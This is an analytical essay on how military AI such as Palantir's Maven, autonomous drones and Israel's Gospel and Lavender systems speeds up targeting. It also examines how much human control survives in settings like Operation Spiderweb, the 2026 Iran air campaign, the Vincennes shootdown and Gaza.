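# Military AI in new and unstable settings, and the pace of combat

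## The argument in outline, and the terms it needs

Military artificial intelligence is software that sorts intelligence, proposes targets, steers weapons and sometimes picks out what a weapon attacks. Armed forces have used automation for decades, mostly in narrow roles such as shooting down incoming missiles. In Ukraine, and in the US air campaign against Iran in 2026, they have given newer kinds of AI a much broader role. The software ends up being used in places and against opponents it was not built or tested for, and it shortens the time between seeing a target and striking it. Both effects worry critics, who fear that a mistake made at that speed could widen a war before anyone stepped in.

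### One strike, step by step

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked bombers on airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones that it had smuggled in by truck. The operation, known as Spiderweb, is a useful case because the Ukrainians have described it at length. Military planners divide an attack like this into a series of steps called a kill chain, which are usually to find a target, identify it, decide whether to strike, strike it and assess the result.

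People found the targets before any drone took off. Vasyl Malyuk, the head of the SBU, told Interfax-Ukraine that the pilots arrived at a control point at five in the morning, handed over their phones and were each given a specific aircraft to attack, with a model of the terrain around it. According to UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal account, 117 drones then took off at once from four trucks, and pilots in Kyiv steered them over the mobile phone network.

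People and software both helped identify the targets. Each drone carried a small computer, a camera and a modem, and the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that SBU teams had studied the shapes of the aircraft types they meant to hit so that they could prepare the guidance software. Operators still picked the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

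The drones struck in one of two ways. The software could fly a drone to set waypoints, and the defense publisher Janes thinks operators probably took manual control near the target. But some drones lost their signal and continued along a planned route under AI guidance, and their warheads detonated automatically at the designated target, according to the technical description in Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*. No person was involved in the last moments of those strikes, although a person had assigned the target aircraft beforehand.

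People again did the assessment, which is the least reliable step. The Security Service of Ukraine announced that it had destroyed 41 aircraft. Euromaidan Press relays a version in which the drones struck 41 aircraft, many of which were beyond repair while others needed long reconstruction. Both versions rely on Ukraine's own count.

### Kinds of system, and where the person stands

A decision-support system is software that sorts data and proposes targets or plans, but leaves the decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir and used by US Central Command against Iran. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers, distinguish three steps in a military operation. Leaders decide to start the operation, staffs run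 a targeting process, and operators use particular weapons against the resulting targets. Maven belongs to the targeting process, so Horowitz and Kahn do not count it as a weapon.

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the lethal decision is moving from the drone to the software that commands it, and that the definition of a weapon should change accordingly. A UN expert group moved partly in that direction on September 4, 2026, when it agreed to characterize a lethal autonomous weapon as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated with the weapon. That would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile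 battery, since the battery can fire without it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari says he thinks the new wording is looser and might include any sensor that could feed data into a targeting cycle. The definition affects which rules apply, but it matters less for the speed of combat, because software can set the pace for those who fire weapons even if it fires none itself.

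An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A supervised weapon does the same while an operator watches and can override it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Both ideas date back to at least the 1980s, when the United States fielded the Patriot missile system and a shipborne gun, the Close-In Weapon System. Both systems can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. It is less clear whether anyone has fielded a weapon that searches for and attacks targets on its own across open ground. Ukrainian intelligence describes Russia's V2U drone that way. Bondar and Mande write in a CSIS paper that nobody has yet achieved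 full autonomy on board a drone and that the V2U comes closest, but later in the paper they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, shows why weapons are hard to classify by autonomy. It can recognize and track targets, coordinate with other drones and carry out a whole mission alone, which would make it an autonomous weapon. Anduril has marketed it with a supervising operator, which would make it a supervised one. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said that an operator must make the final decision on every target, which would make it neither, and more like an ordinary guided weapon. The hardware is the same in all three cases. Just Security concludes that the choice to let a system act alone matters as much as its capacity to do so. This also means that a commander under pressure could reclassify a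 weapon overnight by changing an instruction.

People commonly describe a person's role in an attack as in, on or out of the loop. Someone in the loop must approve each attack, someone on the loop can only veto it, and someone out of the loop can do neither in time. An operator who has a veto button but only half a second to press it is formally on the loop but in practice out of it. US policy does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

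Approval can also become outdated before the weapons arrive. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation, it is hard to say whether the officer who approved the original attack also approved this one.

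### What "fast" means

Writers on military AI use the word "speed" for at least three different quantities, and the argument goes wrong if they run together.

One kind of speed is how fast a weapon travels. During the Cold War, planners expected nuclear warheads to arrive 10 to 30 minutes after launch, and they built their warning systems around that interval. AI has little to do with this kind of speed. Another kind is how fast a person or machine makes a single decision. The Patriot decides faster than a person could. A typical drone strike in Ukraine involves three to six people, including a commander who makes the decision.

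The last is how many engagements a force completes in a day. "Pace of combat" means this number together with how quickly each engagement follows the one before. The pace can rise even as the weapons get slower. By the CSIS count, Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, or around 170 drones and seven missiles a day. The propeller-driven drones are much slower than the missiles. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, when a moderator asked what was new about AI in that war, the political scientist Steven Feldstein likewise used the word "scale" and pointed to targeting with Maven.

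When the daily number of proposed targets rises, the time to check each one shrinks only if the number of reviewers doesn't keep up. Hypothetically, one officer with eight hours to review 100 targets has just under five minutes for each. If software lengthens the list to 1,000, the same officer has 29 seconds for each, while ten officers sharing the list would again have just under five minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said that people make the final strike decisions in the Iran campaign. That would be true whether they had five minutes or 29 seconds for each target.

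Human control depends on the decision window, the time in which a person can still change or stop a use of force. Even a slow weapon can have a short decision window. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that both sides in Ukraine have worked on drones that store the image of a target, lock on to it and home in even if jamming cuts the link to the operator. The window for such a drone may close when the link is lost, even if the drone still has a long flight ahead.

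### New settings and unstable ones

A new setting is a place, opponent or task that differs from the ones engineers built and tested the system for. An unstable setting is a crisis or standoff in which signals are ambiguous and striking first seems advantageous. Errors are more likely in a new setting and have worse consequences in an unstable one. Either condition can occur without the other.

A military exercise can be new to an AI system and still be stable. In September 2026 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps flew a drone swarm at Fort Bragg in North Carolina. If the swarm's software had never encountered that terrain or that task, the setting was new, but it was stable because there was no enemy to respond to a mistake.

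The shooting-down of a US Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, in 2019 was roughly the reverse. Iran's Revolutionary Guard destroyed it near the Strait of Hormuz. The machine was familiar and was doing the job its makers designed it for, but the politics were volatile. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, called it off less than an hour beforehand and turned to cyberattacks instead. An article in The Forge, an Australian military education journal, suggests that Iran's leaders had expected a mild reaction because the aircraft carried no crew.

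Both conditions were present on July 3, 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, was designed to defend fleets at sea against massed missile attacks. In the Gulf, it operated with airliners overhead, and the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats that morning. The Forge blames Aegis for mistaking the airliner for a fighter. But the US Navy's inquiry found that the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending. The crew's misreading was as much at fault as the system. Iran's leaders called the shootdown deliberate.

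### The five premises

The case for concern joins these pieces into a chain of five claims.

1. AI shortens the kill chain.
2. A shorter kill chain leaves people less time to check.
3. Systems err more in new settings.
4. In unstable settings opponents answer errors quickly, and the fighting may spread.
5. Rivalry discourages each side from slowing down.

Much of this comes from *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017), which drew on the Cold War to argue that autonomous weapons would feed an arms race and make crises harder to contain. Each of the five claims has an obvious weak point, and the following sections test them in turn.

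The first premise uses the word "AI" too broadly. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Maven is accelerating targeting in Iran, but is much more doubtful that the US military can soon put AI into physical autonomous systems. AI may be shortening the part of the chain that staff officers handle, while hardly changing the part carried out by the weapon.

The second premise is not automatically true, because minutes saved on finding a target could go into checking it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect that good automation could give leaders more time in a crisis. Whether it does depends on how commanders use the time saved and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

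The third has the strongest technical support. Older military software follows hand-written rules, and Horowitz and colleagues note that it often performs poorly in situations its developers did not foresee. Newer systems that learn from data have other weaknesses, and militaries are using them for a wider range of tasks than the bounded systems that came before. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, ranks this expansion as more urgent than autonomy itself. But people also perform badly in unfamiliar settings, as the Vincennes crew did, so military AI has to be compared with people rather than with perfection.

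The historical record on the fourth premise is less alarming than the theory. Escalation is accidental when it results from an act that no responsible commander intended, and inadvertent when a deliberate act crosses a line the actor did not know the opponent had drawn. Horowitz and colleagues know of no war that began by accident, and they write that accidents between states have often raised tensions without leading to escalation. The Forge reports that wargames and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that the loss of a drone provokes milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. But past crises may have stayed contained because people had time to hesitate, as Trump did in 2019. The extreme case, still hypothetical, is a flash war, in which opposing automated systems escalate before people can intervene.

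The fifth premise explains why the other problems might not correct themselves. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would hand lethal decisions to machines only when events moved too fast for humans to react, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor were "more willing to delegate authority to machines". Yet militaries also have selfish reasons for restraint. Altmann and Sauer note that an autonomous weapon that goes wrong may kill its own side's troops faster than anyone can stop it, which gives commanders a motive to keep a person in the decision chain.

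## How AI makes engagements faster

In a planned air campaign, most of the time between choosing a target and striking it goes to staff work. Defense One (2026) describes the process, following an account by Shashank Joshi of The Economist. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of buildings, such as schools, that nobody may strike. A weaponeer matches targets with the available munitions, a lawyer explains the consequences of various strikes, and planners turn the database into a war plan. Operations staff then write orders for individual units. AI can save time because much of this work is searching, comparing and copying.

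### What Maven does at each step

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. The system had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

AI most obviously saves time in gathering data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Maven puts the feeds on one map, and Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search the video and satellite images and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst then checks the label. No staff could look at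 everything unaided. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery.

The next step is to rank what the models have found. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. This became easier after late 2024, when Palantir added Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. Language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over its terms of use.

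Once a user selects a target, Maven proposes aircraft or other units that could strike it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving each detection from one to the next by hand.

The software also drafts and sends orders. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how this works for artillery. When a person approves a strike, Maven sends the target's details and the fire order straight to the Army's artillery control system, so nobody has to retype them. After the strike, Maven can go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare.

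Some of this predates the current wave of AI. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* points out that planners have long used software to estimate the chance of destroying a target and the likely harm to civilians. The newer gain in speed comes from joining the steps together. Lawyers and commanders still choose how long to spend on their advice and decisions.

### When a drone needs no radio link

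Maven saves time before anyone launches a weapon, while a drone that picks out its target with its own camera and computer saves time after launch.

An ordinary attack drone sends video to a pilot and receives steering commands. The pilot is busy until the drone hits something, and if jamming breaks the link, the crew usually has to start again with another drone. A drone that can finish the attack alone removes both limits. Hypothetically, a pilot who steers each drone for 15 minutes can make four attacks an hour, but could make 20 if each drone took only three minutes to launch and assign a target. The number of attacks under way at once would then depend on the supply of drones rather than on the number of pilots and free radio channels.

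Weapons that need no link have existed for decades. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that early Tomahawk cruise missiles, from before satellite navigation, found their way by matching the ground below them with stored terrain maps. Those missiles flew to places that people had chosen in advance, whereas a drone that can recognize a tank can follow it when it moves, so the drone's crew does not have to find it again.

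It is hard to say how much time this has saved. In the Spiderweb operation, the guidance software made attacks more reliable when the signal failed, but it did not let a pilot carry out more attacks. Russia's V2U drone would go further if it works as Ukrainian intelligence describes.

### Twenty people and 2,000

The most cited figure for Maven's effect comes from a series of exercises. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment formation, began using Maven in 2020 in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. General John Cogbill said the original idea was to use AI to find targets in wide-area surveillance and pass them digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain" (MeriTalk, 2024). The first test did not go especially well. Later exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets.

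Probasco (2024) reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* that a cell of roughly 20 people in the corps had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which more than 2,000 people supported. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in June 2023. The team withheld details of the system because the military was still using it.

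This is good evidence that Maven saves labor, but weaker evidence that it speeds up engagements, because it compares the sizes of two staffs and gives no times for either. The soldiers were also firing at practice targets, which do not hide or shoot back.

*Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an official collection of U.S. Air Force statistics, puts the staff of the coalition's air operations center at 1,966 on March 21, 2003. If the figure of 2,000 refers to that staff, the comparison is between a small cell and a whole headquarters that was also running about 1,400 flights a day. That headquarters carried out only 842 missions against fleeting or newly discovered targets in 30 days, about 28 a day. It is impressive for an exercise cell to match that performance, but this does not explain how a force could hit 1,000 targets in a day.

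The Army wants to make targeting decisions much faster than it did in 2003. Its leaders told Probasco's team that they wanted firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to reject a target.

Senior officials have made stronger claims with less evidence. In March 2026 Admiral Cooper said that AI could reduce processes that had taken hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not identify the software. He also did not say which processes had become faster, and the claim is much more plausible for a database search than for a whole kill chain. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language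 models added a fivefold gain. CSIS repeats both numbers without supporting measurements.

### The strike rate in Iran

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the attack on Iran had struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, according to the Department of War transcript *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*. Stanley later put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. That is an average of about 340 a day. In the same article, Stanley said that the campaign had used Maven to conduct strikes across the whole battle space.

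The pace varied a good deal. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reported that US aircraft had hit nearly 2,000 targets after 100 hours, which implies a rate of only about 315 a day after the first day. The rate then rose to between 450 and 500 a day, based on the total of about 6,000 that CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gave on March 12. CENTCOM's March 28 update gave a total of more than 11,000, or roughly 310 a day since the previous sheet, and in the last stretch the rate fell to around 220. These daily rates are approximate because the totals are rounded.

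Whether this was unusually fast depends on the comparison. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the monitoring group Airwars, found that the United States and Israel together hit about 1,000 targets a day in the opening days, more than in any campaign of recent decades. Airwars also warns that targets, strikes and munitions are different measures, and that militaries choose which of them to publish. Official figures for the older wars mostly count flights or aimpoints, the exact spots where bombs are meant to land. A single target, such as an air base, can contain many aimpoints. The table draws on Airwars, the Air Force statistics, the US government audit *Operation Desert Storm Air War* (1996), and historical figures collected in *Early Lessons of Epic Fury* (Hadley, Gordon and colleagues, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026).

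| Campaign | Published count | Average per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | about 40,000 air-to-ground sorties in 43 days | 930 sorties | *Operation Desert Storm Air War* |
| Serbia, 1999 | 10,484 strike sorties in 78 days | 134 sorties | Hadley and colleagues |
| Iraq, 2003 | 19,898 aimpoints in 30 days | 660 aimpoints | U.S. Air Force |
| Islamic State, from 2014 | just over 3,000 targets in six months | 17 targets | Airwars |
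| Gaza, 2023 (Israel) | 11,000 targets in 23 days | 480 targets | Airwars |
| Yemen, 2025 | over 1,000 targets in 52 days | 20 targets | Airwars |
| Iran, 2026 (US only) | 13,000 targets in 38 days | 340 targets | Breaking Defense |

The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the most useful comparison with the US campaign against Iran, but also the easiest to misread. The coalition struck aimpoints in 2003 about twice as fast as the United States struck targets in Iran. But nearly four-fifths of the 2003 aimpoints came from attacks in support of ground troops or in "kill boxes", zones where pilots could attack the enemy forces they found, while the campaign against Iran was an air and missile campaign. Without those attacks, the 2003 rate drops to about 144 aimpoints a day, less than half the rate in Iran.

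The published figures are too inconsistent to show how many bombs each Iranian target received. The Washington Examiner reported that the United States used just over 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets in the first 100 hours, which would make a "target" much the same as an aimpoint. Caine said after only 57 hours that the force had delivered tens of thousands of pieces of ordnance, so the two figures must cover different things.

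CSIS writes that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what was possible before Maven, which is hard to reconcile with the record. On March 21, 2003, coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003). The White House's *America’s Warriors Are Obliterating Iranian Terror Regime with Unrelenting Force* (2026) claimed only that the Iran campaign had delivered twice the air power of the 2003 opening. Airwars' figure of 150 targets for the opening strikes of the 1991 war comes closest to supporting a tenfold rise, but much besides software changed between 1991 and 2026.

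### How much of the pace comes from AI

Skeptics can explain most of the first day without AI. Caine called the attack the culmination of "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Israeli intelligence had spent years watching Tehran through hacked traffic cameras. In the 30 days before the war, the United States moved two carrier groups, hundreds of fighters and dozens of tankers into position. A force with a finished target list and enough aircraft can strike very quickly once ordered.

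A rough comparison of targets hit per aircraft does not suggest a tenfold increase between 2003 and the Iran campaign. Hadley and colleagues report that the Iran campaign used fewer aircraft than the wars of 1991, 1999 and 2003, and they estimate that around 300 fighters and at least 20 bombers took part. The coalition had 786 fighters and bombers in 2003. Dividing each campaign's daily count by its number of aircraft gives about one target per combat aircraft per day in Iran, and about 0.8 aimpoints in 2003. The gap between the two numbers means little, because targets and aimpoints are different units and both counts include targets hit by missiles from ships.

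Better weapons are another rival explanation for the higher strike rate. General John Jumper, a former Air Force chief of staff, recalled that only about 10 percent of munitions in the 1991 war were precision weapons. The share in 2003 was 68 percent. An aircraft that needs only one bomb per target can attack several targets in one flight, which would raise the strike rate even if staff still planned on paper.

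The 2025 US campaign in Yemen is the strongest evidence against giving Maven most of the credit for the pace of strikes in Iran. Central Command already had Maven in 2024, yet the United States averaged just under 20 targets a day against the Houthis, an armed group that controls much of Yemen. In Iran it averaged 17 times as many. The software had improved in the meantime, but the larger change was that the president had ordered a much bigger war and the Pentagon had sent the forces to fight it.

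AI could still have mattered in ways that these comparisons miss. Planners may have used Maven to draw up even the target lists that took months to prepare. AI can also help find new targets when a list runs out. According to the Israeli magazine +972, before October 2023 Israel's air force would run out of targets of military value if it struck 100 to 200 a day. An AI system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", then allowed it to find new ones fast enough to keep going. Something similar may have happened in Iran. On March 11, when the US had struck about 5,500 targets, President Trump reportedly told Axios that there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces went on to strike some 7,500 more. Some of those may have been repeat attacks or targets of little value, but somebody had to find and process hundreds a day, which is the work Maven does best.

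The Pentagon's usage figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next during the campaign, and that peak daily use of its language models reached about 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text these models process). Heavy use shows that staff found the tool helpful, or at least were ordered to use it. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what Maven had produced in Iran. Knowing how many of the 13,000 targets were on a list before the war began, and how long the others took to get from detection to strike, would settle much of the argument.

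Most outside analysts are cautious about crediting AI. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the strike rate as "seemingly enabled" by AI. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* stresses that the software works only because of decades of investment, extensive infrastructure and skilled people. On the present evidence, AI probably did more to keep the campaign going at hundreds of targets a day, with fewer staff, than to produce the first thousand targets.

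### What stays slow

Planning software does not shorten physical delays such as flight time. The B-2 bombers that attacked Iran's underground sites made a 37-hour round trip from the United States.

Some delays come from the way air forces organize their work. The US military plans most air strikes on a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe its stages. Headquarters issues its guidance 72 hours before the day of the strikes. Between 60 and 36 hours beforehand, staff choose and rank the targets, then lock the list. From 48 to 18 hours beforehand, they select weapons and assign aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers. They spend the next six hours writing the air tasking order, which gives every flight its call sign, radio frequencies, refueling points and time over the target. A separate process handles unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft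 wait on call for it.

A cycle of this length does not limit the number of strikes per day. Each tasking order covers 24 hours, so staff begin a new cycle every day and several cycles overlap. An air force can hit 1,000 targets today that it selected three days ago. The totals from Iran are therefore evidence of a high pace of combat, but they don't show that any individual target moved through the kill chain faster than it would have in 2003. Cooper's remark about seconds is more directly relevant to the speed of individual targeting, but it included no details.

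The long cycle makes it hard to change plans. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the 2003 invasion, was repeatedly frustrated by waits of three or four days to strike a few dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Moving one aircraft to a new target can leave another without an escort or a tanker, and planners working by hand rarely have time to work out all the consequences.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could help a great deal here. Assigning aircraft now takes 12 to 18 hours but might take only a few with AI, and writing the tasking order could become nearly automatic. Choosing the right weapon and tactics for each target would still need experienced people. These are projections for software that does not exist yet. The Air Force has several newer planning tools, some of which use AI, but the two researchers found none that manages the whole cycle. They are optimistic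 mainly because companies such as FedEx and UPS solve similar scheduling problems every day, though they acknowledge that UPS, unlike the Air Force, does not have to operate in contested territory.

Supply also limits the pace of engagements. Artillery that finds targets faster runs out of ammunition sooner. To get more, units report their stocks and expected needs for the next three days in forms that are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate. Logistics officers then check the numbers, write the order by hand and arrange transport by voice, email and chat. If trucks cannot keep up, faster targeting only adds to the list of targets that the artillery has no shells to fire at.

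According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the biggest obstacle to speeding up engagements with AI is access to data. Writing the software would be easier, because the information it needs sits in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep for themselves and are often reluctant to share. Even when software can reach the data, it may process an outdated entry as quickly as a correct one. The US strike on a school in Minab showed this danger.

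The CSET study gives an example of how small a gap in a planning system's data can be. The system needs to send four long-range missiles against a target, and it finds a squadron with two suitable jets and two available pilots. But only pilots with a particular qualification may fire that missile, and the squadron keeps those records itself, so someone has to contact the squadron to ask whether the two pilots are qualified.

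## What happens to human control when time is short

The second premise is that a shorter kill chain leaves people less time to check. Officials usually answer that a human still makes every final decision. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that this may not be enough to ensure control. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch, but nobody from the Pentagon or the companies that sell it software. Both sides accept that a person approves the strikes, but they disagree about how much control that approval provides.

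### What a person needs in order to be in control

A person controls an attack if they could recognize a bad one and prevent it. To do that, they need time to check, information from outside the system they are checking, some understanding of how that system can fail, and the power to stop the attack.

Suppose an officer is looking at a building that software has labeled as a barracks. In ten seconds, the officer can do little more than read the label. An hour allows a real check, but only if the officer has another source, such as a recent photograph or a local map. If everything on the screen comes from the same old database entry, an hour of study may make the officer more confident without making the label any more likely to be right. The officer also has to know where the software tends to fail to choose which of several hundred labels to spend the hour checking. An officer who finds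 an error then needs a way to halt the strike, and there may be none once a missile is in flight or a general has promised results by morning.

Having plenty of one of these does not make up for lacking another, so people can lose control even when they have time. Human Rights Watch (2026) blames automation bias, the opacity of machine learning, and the use of statistical inference where the law calls for judgment for this loss of control. Lawyers and campaigners often call the standard they want "meaningful human control". DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the US Department of Defense should keep to it.

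David Deptula, a retired general who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. That distinction is harder to draw in practice, because software that only gives advice can still determine the outcome if the person receiving the advice has no way to question it.

### How much time there is

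Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day, about as many as the United States struck on the first day in Iran. If a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each target, the list takes 500 hours of work. Finishing it within a day would take about 63 people in eight-hour shifts, with 21 on duty at a time. At 20 seconds per target, one person can finish the list in under six hours.

Sixty-three people is a small number compared with the almost 2,000 who staffed the coalition's air operations center in 2003. Planners can also start checking targets long before a war begins. During the 30-day buildup before the attack on Iran, two people working eight hours a day would have had almost 29 minutes for each of the first 1,000 targets. Half an hour per check is only an assumption, and a proper check might need a new satellite image and several specialists. But even if each check took five hours, about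 21 people could have checked all 1,000 targets in those 30 days.

The time available for checking planned strikes therefore depends partly on how many reviewers a military chooses to assign. Adding reviewers helps less when a target appears suddenly and may move. At half an hour per decision, the US Army would need 500 reviewers to meet its goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, and many of the targets would be gone before the reviewers had finished.

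In close defense, distance and missile speed limit the time a crew has to respond, and adding staff cannot extend it. A missile detected 25 kilometers from a ship would reach it in 83 seconds at 300 meters per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 28 seconds at 900 meters per second.

The crew can use only part of that time to decide. Suppose the radar needs ten seconds to establish a track, and the ship's own interceptor, flying at 1,000 meters per second, has to meet the missile at least five kilometers out. The crew then has about 52 seconds to decide about the slower missile and only seven to decide about the faster one. Adding reviewers would not help, because consulting each other might take up the seven seconds. A navy can try to detect missiles farther away, or its commanders can decide in advance when the system may fire by itself. They may have hours to make that earlier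 decision, so humans keep some control, but over a kind of situation rather than a particular target.

### Three minutes and 40 seconds aboard the Vincennes

The captain of the USS Vincennes had more time than that in 1988, when the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. About seven minutes passed between the airliner's takeoff at Bandar Abbas and the launch of two missiles.

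One of the ship's two guns had jammed during the fight with the gunboats, and the ship was turning so hard that loose equipment fell about in the combat center. The airliner had left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match to the timetable. The crew sent repeated radio warnings and got no answer.

The first serious error was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders that reply to radar with a code, and the airliner was sending a civilian one. But an operator reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Investigators thought the operator had left the equipment pointed at the airport, which military aircraft also used, for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The military code probably came from a different aircraft on the ground.

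After that, the crew interpreted new information to fit the idea of an attacking fighter, and some of them reported that the climbing airliner was descending. Investigators concluded that stress, "task fixation" and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role.

The crew would have done better to trust the machine's altitude readings, so the case does not fit the usual picture of automation bias. Better displays might also have helped. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so officers had to read it off a smaller display and work out for themselves whether it was rising or falling. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended changes to the displays when he reviewed the inquiry.

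Rogers had the power to hold fire and used it for a while, letting the aircraft come closer than the 20 nautical miles at which his crew had said they would shoot. The ship also had the right information, but it did not reach him in a usable form within three minutes and 40 seconds. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, who was not in a gun battle, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. This suggests that the load on the Vincennes crew mattered as well as the short time.

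The Vincennes case supports the second premise for close defense, but it also supports the argument for better automation, because a simple alert that the airliner was climbing might have saved 290 lives. Automation can also lead to mistaken shootdowns, as when US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Twenty seconds for each name

Israel's campaign in Gaza is the best-known case in which officers reportedly had very little time to review planned strikes. The Israeli military has used at least two AI systems to generate targets. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. According to +972, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group.

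Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that the Gospel, an AI system, had produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. Israel attacked about half of those. A team that could spend a week on each target at the old rate would have had to be hundreds of times larger to do the same at the new one.

The journalist Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report on Lavender drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The military approved its use for choosing people to attack after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding the system about 90 percent accurate. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the armed groups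 had no women in their fighting ranks. The officer claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

A reviewer who checks only whether the target is male can catch the system's mistake if it marks a woman, but will approve a male civil defense worker or a man who has been given a militant's old phone. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names would have been wrong, though Israel did not attack everyone on the list.

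The Israeli military disputes this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the conditions of international law and the military's own stricter rules. The military was describing what analysts were required to do, while the officers were describing what happened in practice, so both could be partly true. But the accounts contradict each other on what Lavender was for. The claim about 20 seconds comes from a small number of anonymous people, and outsiders have no records to check it against.

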